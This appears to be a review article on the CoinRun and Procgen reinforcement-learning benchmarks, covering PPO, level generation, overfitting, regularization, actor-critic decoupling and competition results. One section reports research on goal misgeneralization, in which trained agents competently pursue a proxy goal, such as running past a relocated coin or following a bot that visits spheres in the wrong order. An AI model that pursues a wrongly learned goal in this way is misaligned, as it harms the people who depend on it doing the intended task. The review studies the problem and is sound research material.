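# CoinRun and Procgen as testbeds for wrongly learned goals and for interpreting reinforcement-learning agents

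## Reinforcement-learning agents and the two ways they fail on new levels

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot's workshop. A number called the reward measures how well it did, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make actions that led to reward more likely. Researchers have used two sets of small video games, CoinRun and the Procgen Benchmark, to study what agents that do well in training have learned to do.

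### One level of CoinRun

A CoinRun level is a strip of platforms. A character starts at the far left, and a single coin sits at the far right, with saws, pacing enemies and chasms in between. Touching any of these hazards kills the character. At every time step the agent receives an observation, here a 64-by-64-pixel colour image centred on the character, and returns an action, such as "right" or "up and right". *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game with just one reward, a fixed positive amount for taking the coin. The agent earns nothing for moving right, staying alive or clearing a saw. An episode is one run through a level, and it ends when the character dies, takes the coin or reaches 1,000 time steps.

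The image shows only the character's surroundings, so the coin is out of view until the character nears the end of the level. A good CoinRun player therefore has to head right for most of an episode without seeing the coin.

The total reward an agent collects in an episode is its return. Training algorithms usually discount the return, so a reward counts for less the longer it takes to arrive. CoinRun agents normally train with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, so a coin n steps away is worth 0.999ⁿ of its full value, which gives the agent a mild incentive to hurry. A near-perfect player needs between 50 and 500 steps depending on the level, so the coin is worth about 95% of its full value on a short, easy level and about 61% on a long one.

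The agents used here have a policy, or actor, which assigns a probability to each available action given the current image, and a value function, or critic, which estimates the discounted reward still to come. In CoinRun the coin is the only source of reward, so the critic's output can be read as the probability that the agent will finish the level, discounted for the time this will take, as Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) note in *Understanding RL Vision*.

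Most of the agents in this literature were trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. PPO alternates between playing and updating. The current policy plays many copies of the game at once while the program records each image, action and reward. The algorithm then estimates each action's "advantage", which is how much better or worse the outcome was than the critic had predicted. Suppose the policy assigned a 30% probability to jumping at the edge of a chasm, and the character jumped, landed and reached the coin. The advantage is positive, so the update makes jumping more likely in similar images. If the character had fallen in, the update would have made jumping there less likely.

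How much more likely is the delicate part. PPO goes over the same batch of experience several times, and Schulman and colleagues report that doing this with the older, unprotected objective often wrecks the policy. Their remedy is to cap the gain. Write r for the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and A for its advantage. PPO then maximizes the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

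where "clip" holds r inside the stated range and ε is a small number, typically 0.2. For the successful jump, the expression stops growing once r reaches 1.2, that is, once the probability of jumping has gone from 30% to 36%. For a failed jump there is nothing more to gain below 24%. Taking the minimum of the two terms means that the cap applies only to improvements. An update that moves a probability in the wrong direction still pays the full price.

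Two more terms complete the objective. One pulls the critic's estimates towards the returns that actually followed, and the other gives the policy a small bonus for staying somewhat random, so that it keeps trying different actions. After the update, the new policy plays a fresh batch and the cycle repeats.

The reward affects the agent only during training, when it shapes the network's weights. The finished CoinRun agent takes in an image and outputs a probability for each action. It receives no reward signal and contains no copy of the rule "coins are worth points".

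### From image to action

A network receives the image as 64 × 64 × 3 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. Researchers most often process these numbers with the IMPALA network, named after an earlier DeepMind training system. Hilton and colleagues simplified it for their study of CoinRun, and their version is small enough to follow from input to output.

Its first layer has 16 filters, each a 7-by-7 patch of weights that the network slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the patch by the weights, adds up the products and replaces any negative total with zero. The result, called an activation, is large where the image resembles the pattern in the filter. Each filter produces a grid of activations called a channel, so the layer outputs 16 channels.

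Later layers apply the same operation to the previous layer's channels instead of to colours, so their filters can respond to combinations of simpler patterns. In the third layer of this network, some channels respond mainly to whole objects such as coins or buzzsaws. Pooling steps between layers merge each 2-by-2 block of activations into one number. Four pooling steps shrink the grid from 64 by 64 to 4 by 4, by which point there are 32 channels. The resulting 512 numbers pass through "dense" layers, where every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer. The last dense layer has ten outputs.

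One output is the value estimate. The other nine are raw scores for the game's nine actions. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With only three actions, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program picks the next action at random according to these probabilities, so even a well-trained agent occasionally makes a bad move by chance.

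The actor and critic share the same convolutional layers but can rely on different features of the image. The network also has no memory, and a single image does not show which way the character is moving. The original CoinRun therefore paints two small squares in the corner whose shades encode the character's velocity. The later Procgen version leaves them out, which makes the game considerably harder.

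### Old levels, new levels and altered levels

A program generates each CoinRun level from a number called a seed, and a new seed gives a new level. Researchers can therefore train an agent on some levels and test it on others, which was rare in reinforcement learning when the game appeared.

An agent may have memorized its training levels, so its score on unseen levels from the same generator is more informative. The difference between the two scores is the generalization gap. Agents that Cobbe and colleagues trained on 100 levels completed about 99% of those levels and about 67% of new ones. A small gap does not prove competence, because a predictor that performs at chance on both training and test data has a gap of zero, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

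Their survey also distinguishes between testing on new levels from the training distribution and testing on levels from a different distribution. Researchers create the second kind of level by changing the generator, for instance so that it places the coin somewhere else or draws the scene in other colours. These levels are called out of distribution because no seed of the original generator would have produced them.

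This matters for CoinRun because every level from the standard generator has its coin at the right-hand end. An agent that heads for coins and an agent that simply runs right until the level stops would both collect the reward, even across ten thousand unseen levels. An excellent score on new levels is therefore good evidence that an agent can play, but not evidence of which of these two things it is doing.

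### Capability failure and goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used CoinRun to distinguish two ways an agent can fail once the level generator changes.

In a capability failure, the agent no longer acts competently. The conference slides of Langosco and colleagues give the example of an agent shown images with altered contrast. The level and the coin were unchanged, but the skills the agent had learned on normal images did not carry over. In the group's experiments, a capability failure meant that the character died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end of the level.

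In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills on new levels but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the end, and then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it ran to the end of the level, often passing the coin on the way. It had learned the proxy goal of running to the right, which earned the same reward as getting the coin during training but not on the altered levels.

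A character that falls into a chasm earns zero, and so does one that skilfully reaches the far wall without the coin. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at what the agent did as well as its score.

An agent's "goal" in this sense is a description of its behaviour. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, say that their definition requires no inner representation of a goal and no "desire" to pursue it. The behaviour must amount to doing some task well, and that task must not be the intended one. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also require that the agent still be able to do the intended task in the new setting. If the coin sat on a ledge that called for a kind of jump the agent had never mastered, and the character ran on to the end, Shah and colleagues would count that as a capability failure.

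Missing a coin is harmless, but a game with penalties, described by Shah and colleagues, shows why safety researchers regard the competent failure as the more serious one. The agent moves through a 3D world and must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training it shared the world with an expert bot that visited them correctly, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's images upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot just as capably and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its past reward. Its score was heavily negative, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

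Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that is good at pursuing its goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one poses only the risk of accidents. This comparison seems right, though accidents can also be serious, since one with heavy machinery can kill people. Applying results from games to powerful AI systems that resist their operators is an extrapolation that no CoinRun experiment tests.

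Another concern is that the usual remedy, improving generalization in the ordinary sense, could do nothing for wrongly learned goals or make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a 2022 paper, considers an agent that plans with two internal models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that evaluates those results. Better predictions should make the agent more competent in new situations, but if the evaluating model is biased, they also make the agent more effective at reaching the wrong end.

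The question still matters for larger AI systems. Brown and Young (2026) note in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that developers now train leading systems in several stages, some meant to instil particular values. Predicting how a system will behave in unfamiliar situations therefore requires knowing how all its training stages combine. Brown and Young returned to small maze-playing agents to study this.

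### A correct reward and a wrong goal

CoinRun rewards the agent only for reaching the coin, wherever the coin is, so these failures don't come from a badly written reward. Badly written rewards are a much older worry. Designers often fail to write down what they want, a mistake called reward misspecification, and an agent then finds an unintended way to score well, which is called specification gaming.

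Langosco and colleagues distinguish a faulty reward from a misgeneralized goal by checking the agent's score under the reward as written. An agent that exploits a faulty reward scores highly while doing something its designers dislike, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly because it is not pursuing the reward. If CoinRun's designers had wanted the agent to collect coins but rewarded it for reaching the right-hand wall, an agent that ran past a coin to the wall would receive the full reward, and the fault would lie in the reward. Under CoinRun's actual rule, which rewards collecting the coin, the same run earns nothing.

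Arguably, the distinction is less sharp than this suggests. The agent never receives the reward rule, only the rewards it produces on the training levels, and those fit "go right" as well as they fit "get the coin". In that sense, the training as a whole left the task underspecified, as Langosco and colleagues say of their own CoinRun and maze experiments. But this affects what to call the failure more than how to fix it. Rewriting the reward wouldn't fix this agent, because the reward is already correct. The agent needed training levels where going right was not enough to get the coin.

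OpenAI released CoinRun in 2018 and included it a year later in the Procgen Benchmark, a set of sixteen games with computer-generated levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) describes the benchmark. OpenAI built both to measure how well agents perform on levels they have not seen before. Hilton and colleagues then used CoinRun to study the inside of a trained network, and Langosco's group, formed through the research programme AI Safety Camp, altered several Procgen games to show agents pursuing the wrong goal.

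## How CoinRun and Procgen generate levels and measure generalization

OpenAI's researchers built CoinRun because the usual tests in reinforcement learning could not show whether an agent had learned to play or had memorized a level. The standard testbed was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games. Researchers trained an agent on a game and reported its score on the same game, where it repeatedly encountered nearly identical situations. Cobbe and colleagues compared this to training a supervised-learning program on labelled examples and testing it on the same examples.

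OpenAI had already tried one alternative in *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), which split 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games into 47 for training and 11 for testing. An agent could train on the 47 levels without a time limit, and then got a million time steps of practice on each test level. The reward was mostly for horizontal progress, with 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for speed.

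PPO agents first trained on the 47 training levels averaged 3,128 points on the test levels, about twice the 1,489 of PPO agents trained from scratch. Human players with an hour on each level averaged 7,438. The training levels therefore helped, but not much, and further training on them stopped helping after about 50 million time steps. Repeating what worked is a decent strategy when a level never changes, and a simple script that ignored the screen and replayed the highest-scoring button sequences scored 1,904, more than PPO without the extra levels.

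People designed every Sonic level by hand, and agents struggled to generalize from so few levels. A game that generates its own levels removes the limit on how many agents can train on.

### Building a CoinRun level

The CoinRun generator builds each level from a seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. There are 2³² possible seeds (about 4.3 billion). The generator first picks a difficulty of 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The difficulty influences how many sections the level has, how long and high each one is, and how often obstacles appear. The generator then chooses a type for each section and places the crates, saws, enemies and chasms. It puts the character at the far left and the coin at the far right.

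Cobbe and colleagues wanted a game that existing algorithms could master given enough levels and training, so that a poor score on new levels would indicate poor generalization rather than a game that was too hard. Mixing easy and hard levels helps agents learn the game, because an untrained agent will occasionally reach the coin by chance in a short, easy level, and what it learns there prepares it for longer ones.

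The generator always places the coin at the end of the level, although measuring generalization did not require this. Cobbe and colleagues scattered several coins at random over the platforms in a companion game, CoinRun-Platforms, and Shah and colleagues later modified CoinRun itself so that the coin could appear elsewhere. Fixing the coin at the end keeps the game simple because the agent never has to search for it. CoinRun-Platforms agents had to explore and sometimes retrace their steps. They needed a network with memory and took about 6 billion time steps to converge, compared with the 256 million that Cobbe and colleagues allotted to ordinary CoinRun.

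Fixing the coin's position was a reasonable convenience for testing whether agents cope with unfamiliar platforms and hazards. As a side effect, moving right leads to reward in CoinRun much as it did in Sonic.

### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents, eight on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and one on an unlimited supply of levels. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps, or roughly 2 million episodes, since an episode lasts about 100 time steps on average. The agent with an unlimited supply therefore saw about 2 million different levels, while the agent with 100 levels played each of them about 20,000 times.

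The researchers then ran each finished agent for 10,000 episodes on levels from its training set and 10,000 on new ones. Unlike the Sonic agents, these agents got no practice on the test levels, a condition known as zero-shot evaluation. The team repeated the whole experiment five times with fresh training sets, and did it for two networks. One was Nature-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers that researchers often used for Atari games. The other was the deeper IMPALA network. These are the percentages of levels the agents solved:

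| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA, training levels | IMPALA, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

An agent overfits when it learns the particulars of its training levels instead of skills that carry over to new ones. Cobbe and colleagues report substantial overfitting with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and with Nature-CNN they could still detect it at 16,000. The 4,000 figure is best treated as rough because overfitting depends heavily on the network. At 4,000 levels, the Nature-CNN agents' success rate was 12 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels, while the gap for IMPALA agents was under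 two points. With only 100 training levels, the IMPALA agents did no better than the Nature-CNN agents on new levels.

The number of training levels needed also depends on the game. In another companion game, RandomMazes, the agent sees only a 9-by-9 patch of the maze around itself. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those mazes but only 87% of new ones, and the gap did not close completely until the training set reached 128,000 mazes.

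The instructions that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues published with the original CoinRun code describe the test levels as a sample of high-difficulty levels, but the paper says training and test levels come from the same distribution. Anyone reusing the code should check which description is correct, because a harder test set would make the generalization gap look larger than it is. The published scores show no sign of such a mismatch, since the IMPALA agents did almost equally well on training levels and new ones once they had 16,000 levels to train on.

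### Regularization, randomness and larger networks

With 500 training levels, the IMPALA agents had a generalization gap of about 19 points, which left plenty of room for improvement. Cobbe and colleagues used this setting to test regularization, which means techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely. These techniques were routine in supervised learning but rare in reinforcement learning, presumably because a generalization gap doesn't show up when agents are trained and tested on the same levels.

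An L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, raised the score on new levels. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, raised it by less. Scores also improved with batch normalization, which rescales the activations after each convolutional layer according to their average and spread in the current batch, and with data augmentation, which here meant covering random rectangles of each image with random colours. Combining the L2 penalty, batch normalization and augmentation worked only slightly better than using one of them, and the researchers suspect that they all address much the same underlying problem.

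Making the agent's behaviour more random helped more than any of these. The researchers either replaced some of the agent's actions with random ones or increased PPO's bonus for more random policies, and each change improved performance on new levels. These agents trained for 512 million time steps, twice as long as most of the regularized ones, so the comparison is not quite even.

Part of the explanation for this result may be that an agent whose moves sometimes go astray can't rely on a memorized sequence of button presses. However, Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier experiments with grid mazes in which randomly repeated actions and random starting points often failed to prevent memorization, and they expect the benefit of randomness to vary a lot between games.

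The team also enlarged the IMPALA network, doubling the number of channels and using five residual blocks instead of three. (A residual block is a group of layers whose output the network adds to the block's input.) The larger network did even better on new levels, but further increases in size brought diminishing returns.

### Sixteen games with one interface

OpenAI's researchers thought CoinRun alone was unlikely to represent all the difficulties that agents face. In December 2019 they released the Procgen Benchmark, with CoinRun as the first of its sixteen games. CoinRun, Ninja, Climber and Jumper are platform games. Maze, Heist and Chaser take place in mazes, and Chaser resembles *Ms. Pac-Man*. In StarPilot, BossFight, Plunder, CaveFlyer and Dodgeball, the player shoots or throws things. In BigFish the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, in FruitBot they collect fruit while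 steering through gaps in walls, in Leaper they cross a road and a river, and in Miner they dig for diamonds while trying not to be crushed.

In each game, the generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues set other requirements for the games. A single processor core had to run thousands of time steps per second. Standard agents had to make real progress within 200 million time steps, without special rewards for exploring and with little or no need for memory. Almost all levels had to be solvable, and the team believes more than 99% are. The same agent code runs on all sixteen games because they all use 64-by-64-pixel colour images and the same 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games.

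Each game has an easy and a hard mode. The mode sets the range of levels the generator draws from, and within either mode some levels are much harder than others. Training in easy mode takes about an eighth of the computing that hard mode needs.

According to OpenAI's package page for *Procgen Benchmark*, the character starts on top of an obstacle or the goal in about 7% of Jumper levels, which ends the episode after one action, nearly always with no reward. Even a perfect Jumper agent therefore can't average much more than 93% of the maximum. OpenAI left such faults in place to keep new results comparable with published ones.

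According to the same page, the code specific to each game is often under 300 lines, and researchers who install the package from source can change it. Moving the coin in CoinRun takes a small edit.

### The protocol and the normalized score

To measure generalization in Procgen, researchers fix the lowest seed and the number of levels. With a lowest seed of 0 and 500 levels, for example, the agent sees the same 500 levels throughout training. The recommended setup is to train on 500 levels for 200 million time steps in hard mode, or on 200 levels for 25 million time steps in easy mode. Researchers then test the agent on the full range of levels without further training. To measure sample efficiency, or how quickly an agent learns, they train and test on the full range.

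Scores in different games are not directly comparable. A perfect CoinRun agent averages 10 points and a very good BigFish agent 40. To combine them, Cobbe and colleagues rescale the average return R in each game:

R_norm = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

Procgen normalizes an agent's average return R as (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min), where R_max is the best achievable return or an estimate of it, and R_min is the return an agent can get without seeing anything. In hard CoinRun, R_max is 10 and R_min is 5. An agent that takes the coin, worth 10 points, on 80% of levels has an average return of 8 and a normalized return of (8 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.6. In hard Maze, R_max is also 10 but R_min is 4, so an average return of 8 gives a normalized return of (8 − 4) / (10 − 4), or about 0.67. The benchmark score is the mean normalized return across the sixteen games.

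The minimum for CoinRun is surprisingly high, at about half of the available reward. Cobbe and colleagues obtained these minimums by training agents on masked images. An agent without memory that gets the same blank image at every step has to use the same action probabilities each time. The CoinRun agent presumably mostly ran right and jumped. Solving 50% of CoinRun levels therefore requires no vision.

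### What the first Procgen experiments found

For each game, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents with the IMPALA network on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and in some cases they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the post that announced the suite, reports that agents need 500 to 1,000 levels before they generalize to new levels at all. The hard-mode protocol uses 500 levels because that is close to where generalization begins, which leaves room for a better training method to improve the results.

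In many games, once the training set had passed a certain size, adding levels also raised the agents' scores on the training levels. In supervised learning, training performance usually falls as the training set grows, because a larger set is harder to fit. The researchers attribute the improvement to a curriculum within the varied set, in which easy levels teach skills the agent can use on hard ones.

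Another of their experiments fits this explanation. For each of eight games, including CoinRun, Maze and Heist, they hand-picked one difficult level and trained an agent only on that level. After 200 million time steps, the average return was zero in all eight games. An agent that starts out acting at random almost never reaches the reward on such a level, so it has nothing to learn from.

The team also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, as on Atari. Every episode began on the same first level, finishing a level led to the next, and any failure ended the episode. In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then shuffled the levels, performance collapsed. They concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".

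This is strong evidence against judging agents by their progress through a fixed sequence of levels, and it agrees with the results on training-set size. An agent that never gets past level 20 has in effect trained on twenty levels, far fewer than the hundreds it would need. It is less clear how well the result applies to any particular Atari game, since the setup only approximates Atari training and the researchers ran it on their own games.

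Larger networks also learned faster and did better on new levels across the Procgen suite, though the benefit varied from game to game. The researchers compared the standard IMPALA network with versions that had two and four times as many channels, and so about four and sixteen times as many weights. The small Nature-CNN, which had done reasonably well on the original CoinRun, almost completely failed to train. PPO was much more consistent across the games than Rainbow, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, although Rainbow did considerably better in a few.

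### Maze and Heist

Two of the other games, Maze and Heist, matter as much as CoinRun for research on which goals agents pursue. In Maze, the player is a mouse that earns 10 points for reaching a piece of cheese, which ends the episode. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, a 2022 paper on learning from recorded play, gives the time limit as 500 steps.

The whole maze is visible at every step, as *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* also notes, so a network without memory has all the information it needs to find the way.

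The generator picks a maze size from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, each with equal probability, and carves the passages with Kruskal's algorithm. The algorithm starts with separate cells and removes the walls between them in random order, skipping any wall whose removal would create a loop. The maze therefore has exactly one route between any two places without doubling back. Only one direction at a fork leads to the cheese, so an observer can often tell from the mouse's turns where it is heading.

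*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) explains that the maze game always uses a grid of 25 by 25 squares and pads the space around smaller mazes. The agent sees an image 64 pixels wide, so each square, including the one with the cheese, is only about two and a half pixels across. Of the 15 actions in the shared interface, only five have different effects: moving up, down, left or right, and staying put.

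Heist adds intermediate targets. The player must steal a gem locked away in a maze, which is also built with Kruskal's algorithm. The locks come in three colours, and each opens only with a key of the same colour found elsewhere in the maze. The generator places keys and locks at random but keeps the level solvable. A level has up to three keys, and *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that their order is always blue, green, red. In a level with all three, the player fetches the blue key and opens the blue lock, then does the same for green and red before reaching the gem.

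The keys the player is holding appear in the top right corner of the screen, so an agent without memory can tell from a single image which locks it can open.

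## What researchers learned about overfitting from Procgen

Agents that train on thousands of Procgen levels usually play new levels about as well as the ones they trained on. Most later studies deliberately used a small training set, typically 200 levels in easy mode, and looked for training methods that generalize better from it. With so few levels, a network can score well in training by recognizing levels it has played before. The main methods discourage this in different ways.

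### Image augmentation

A network trained on only 200 levels can base its moves on incidental details, such as the colour of a wall. Image augmentation makes these details less reliable as cues by changing the training images in ways that should not affect the correct move, such as shifting the picture a few pixels or recolouring it. Augmentation needs more care in games than in photographs, because mirroring a CoinRun level puts the coin on the left and makes moving right the wrong action.

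*Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) pointed out a subtler problem with PPO. PPO uses the ratio r of an action's new probability to its old one. The old probability comes from the original image, so if the new one comes from an altered image, the two can differ even when the network hasn't changed. Suppose the agent gives jumping a 30% probability in the original image and 10% in a recoloured copy. Then r starts at one third instead of 1, and PPO treats the difference as a change in the policy.

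Their method, DrAC, computes the PPO objective on the original images only and subtracts two penalties. One measures how far the action probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original, and the other is the squared difference between the value estimates for the two images. A variant, UCB-DrAC, also chooses among eight alterations during training. It favours those that recently led to high scores but sometimes tries ones it has rarely used.

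Averaged over the sixteen games, UCB-DrAC scored about 40% higher than PPO on new levels and 19% higher on training levels. The median gain on new levels was only 18.5%, so a few games account for much of the average. With the penalties, using random shifts in every game was enough for a 33% gain. The penalties mattered less than one would expect from the argument for them. With the best alteration for each game, they raised the gain from 31% to 38%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

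### How a value function can memorize levels

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, traced part of the overfitting to the critic. They compared two Ninja levels that start with the same arrangement of character, bombs and platform and require the same first move. A trained PPO agent finished the level with a black background in 24 steps and the one with a blue background in 50.

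Reaching the goal earns 10 points, so with a discount factor of 0.999, the first image has a value of 10 × 0.999²⁴, or about 9.76, in the short level and 10 × 0.999⁵⁰, or about 9.51, in the long one. The visible layout doesn't show how long the level is, because the rest of it is off screen. A critic that used only the layout would have to give both images the same value and would be wrong about at least one.

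Training penalizes that error, and with 200 levels the critic can reduce it by learning that a black background means 24 steps to go. Since the background pattern also varies along a level, the critic can use it to track how many steps remain. These cues don't help on a new level, where a black background is unrelated to the level's length.

A bad value estimate affects a finished agent only indirectly, because only the policy chooses moves. The policy and value function usually share convolutional layers, and the value function's error shapes those layers during training. The policy therefore ends up using features that are good at telling training levels apart.

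Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that agents trained on more levels had less accurate critics and did better on new levels. This fits their explanation but is weak evidence for it. More levels are harder to memorize and also teach a better policy, so the correlation could appear even if the actor and critic shared nothing. One of their main examples is Maze, where the whole level is visible, so its length isn't hidden. Memorizing levels may be easier there than tracing the route. Experiments that separate the actor from the critic are a better test.

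### Training the policy and value function apart

Simply giving the actor and critic separate networks makes agents do much worse on Procgen, even on their training levels. The actor's network then learns only from the policy's signal, which is sparse and noisy. Predicting value gives a network much steadier feedback, from which it learns to pick out useful features of the image.

*Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method, PPG, that lets the policy network learn features useful for predicting value without the critic's error interfering in every update. PPG alternates between two phases. In the policy phase, the policy network and a separate critic network train with ordinary PPO updates. In the auxiliary phase, the policy network also trains to predict value through an extra output, while a penalty keeps its action probabilities close to what they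 were before the phase began.

The split also lets the policy and the value function train on the same data a different number of times. One pass over each batch was nearly always best for the policy, while value training in the auxiliary phase benefited from about six. A version of PPG with one shared network did almost as well, as long as the critic's error could not change the shared layers during the policy phase. So keeping the two objectives from interfering seems to matter more than having two networks.

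Cobbe and colleagues designed PPG to learn faster, not to generalize better. Raileanu and Fergus later measured its scores on new levels and compared it with their own method, IDAAC (Invariant Decoupled Advantage Actor-Critic). IDAAC's policy network predicts each action's advantage, while a separate network estimates value. Jumping over a saw is much better than walking into it whether the goal is 20 steps away or 45, so the advantage depends less on the length of the level than value does.

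IDAAC also trains a third network, a discriminator, to predict which of two images from the same episode came first, based on the policy network's features for them. It trains the policy network to make this prediction as uncertain as possible, which removes information about the time remaining. DAAC is the same method without the discriminator. The table gives mean scores in easy mode after 25 million time steps, scaled so that PPO scores 100 in each column.

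| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| UCB-DrAC | 118.9 | 139.7 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG scored best on the levels the agents had trained on, and IDAAC scored best on new ones. IDAAC's discriminator contributed almost nothing on average, since DAAC, which lacks it, scored within two points of IDAAC and the standard deviations are about six. In tests on four games, DAAC did better than both a version whose policy network predicted value instead of advantage and a version that used a single network for everything. These comparisons support the claim that the critic's error harms the policy's features.

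PPG's result fits poorly with the simplest form of that claim, because its policy network learns to predict value and still generalizes far better than PPO's. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to reconcile the findings. They measured how much information PPO agents' features carry about the level and about value. After the actor and critic were separated, the actor's features carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in and 37% more about value, while the critic's carried 35% more about the level. So information about the level's identity is probably what harms generalization, and an actor's features can carry a good deal of information about value without it.

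Garcin and colleagues also prove a bound. If I is the information that the actor's features carry about the level's identity, n is the number of training levels, and values stay between −D/2 and D/2, then

generalization gap ≤ √(2D²·I / n)

An actor whose features contained no information about the level would have no generalization gap. But the bound is only an upper limit, so an agent that can identify its training levels doesn't necessarily overfit to them.

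### The NeurIPS 2020 competition

A competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested many of these ideas under equal conditions. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes its design and results. Entrants submitted training code instead of finished agents, and the organizers ran it. Each agent had 8 million time steps and two hours on one graphics processor to train. The organizers also built four new games that entrants could not see, which made it harder to tune a method to particular games.

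The contest had 545 registered participants. A warm-up round used only CoinRun, and later rounds added more games and a limit of 200 training levels. The final evaluation tested the ten best teams on all twenty games, with one track for generalization from 200 levels and another for sample efficiency with unlimited levels. Each team's score was its best of three trials, so all the scores are slightly inflated.

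The team TRI won both tracks, with a mean normalized score of 0.608 for generalization and 0.768 for sample efficiency, compared with 0.200 and 0.370 for the organizers' PPO baseline. TRI used the single-network form of PPG, randomly shifted images in the auxiliary phase, and a small penalty for doing nothing. Learning quickly and generalizing well were fairly different skills, as the runner-up for sample efficiency came only eighth for generalization.

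The team MSRL took second place for generalization, scoring 0.529 with ordinary PPO. It searched at length over training settings and network sizes and added an L2 penalty on the weights, but found no benefit from augmentation, batch normalization or dropout. (The organizers credit both top places to PPG in their text, but they list MSRL's method as PPO in their results table, as does MSRL in its own description.) PPO thus scored 0.200 or 0.529 depending on tuning and network design, so a percentage gain over PPO is hard to interpret without knowing how much work went into the PPO baseline.

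### Changing the network

The fourth-place entrant, ttom, also used PPO and gained the most from changes to the network. Doubling the number of channels and averaging the output of the last convolutional layer both helped. Five years later, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues studied the averaging step in detail in *Impoola* (2025). They came to the idea by accident, when a programming mistake shrank one layer of an IMPALA network to a tiny fraction of its size and the agent still played well.

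The last convolutional layer of the standard IMPALA network produces 32 channels, each an 8-by-8 grid. The network normally feeds all 2,048 numbers to a dense layer, which holds about 84% of the network's weights. The dense layer has separate weights for each position in the grid, so the network can learn a different response to an enemy in each part of the screen. Impoola replaces each grid with its average, which leaves 32 numbers and removes most of the weights and most of the information about position.

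Trumpp and colleagues checked this by shifting the characters in images from BigFish. The shifts changed the standard network's action probabilities a lot and Impoola's much less. Their largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest IMPALA network they tested, with 35% fewer weights. Most of the gain came from games where the character moves around the screen. In CoinRun and Ninja, the view follows the character, so position on the screen is informative. The standard network did better on these two games in easy mode, especially early in training, but this advantage faded in hard mode.

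Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, trained an agent with VSOP, an algorithm that encourages exploration. They gave the agent the last 16 frames instead of one, filters that extend over time as well as space, and twice as many channels. Its mean score on new levels rose from 0.42 to 0.64. When they gave PPO eight frames and the same kind of filters, it didn't improve comparably and got worse in some games. They suspect that PPO doesn't collect varied enough experience for a more capable network to use, but they did not test this directly.

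### Scores in 2026

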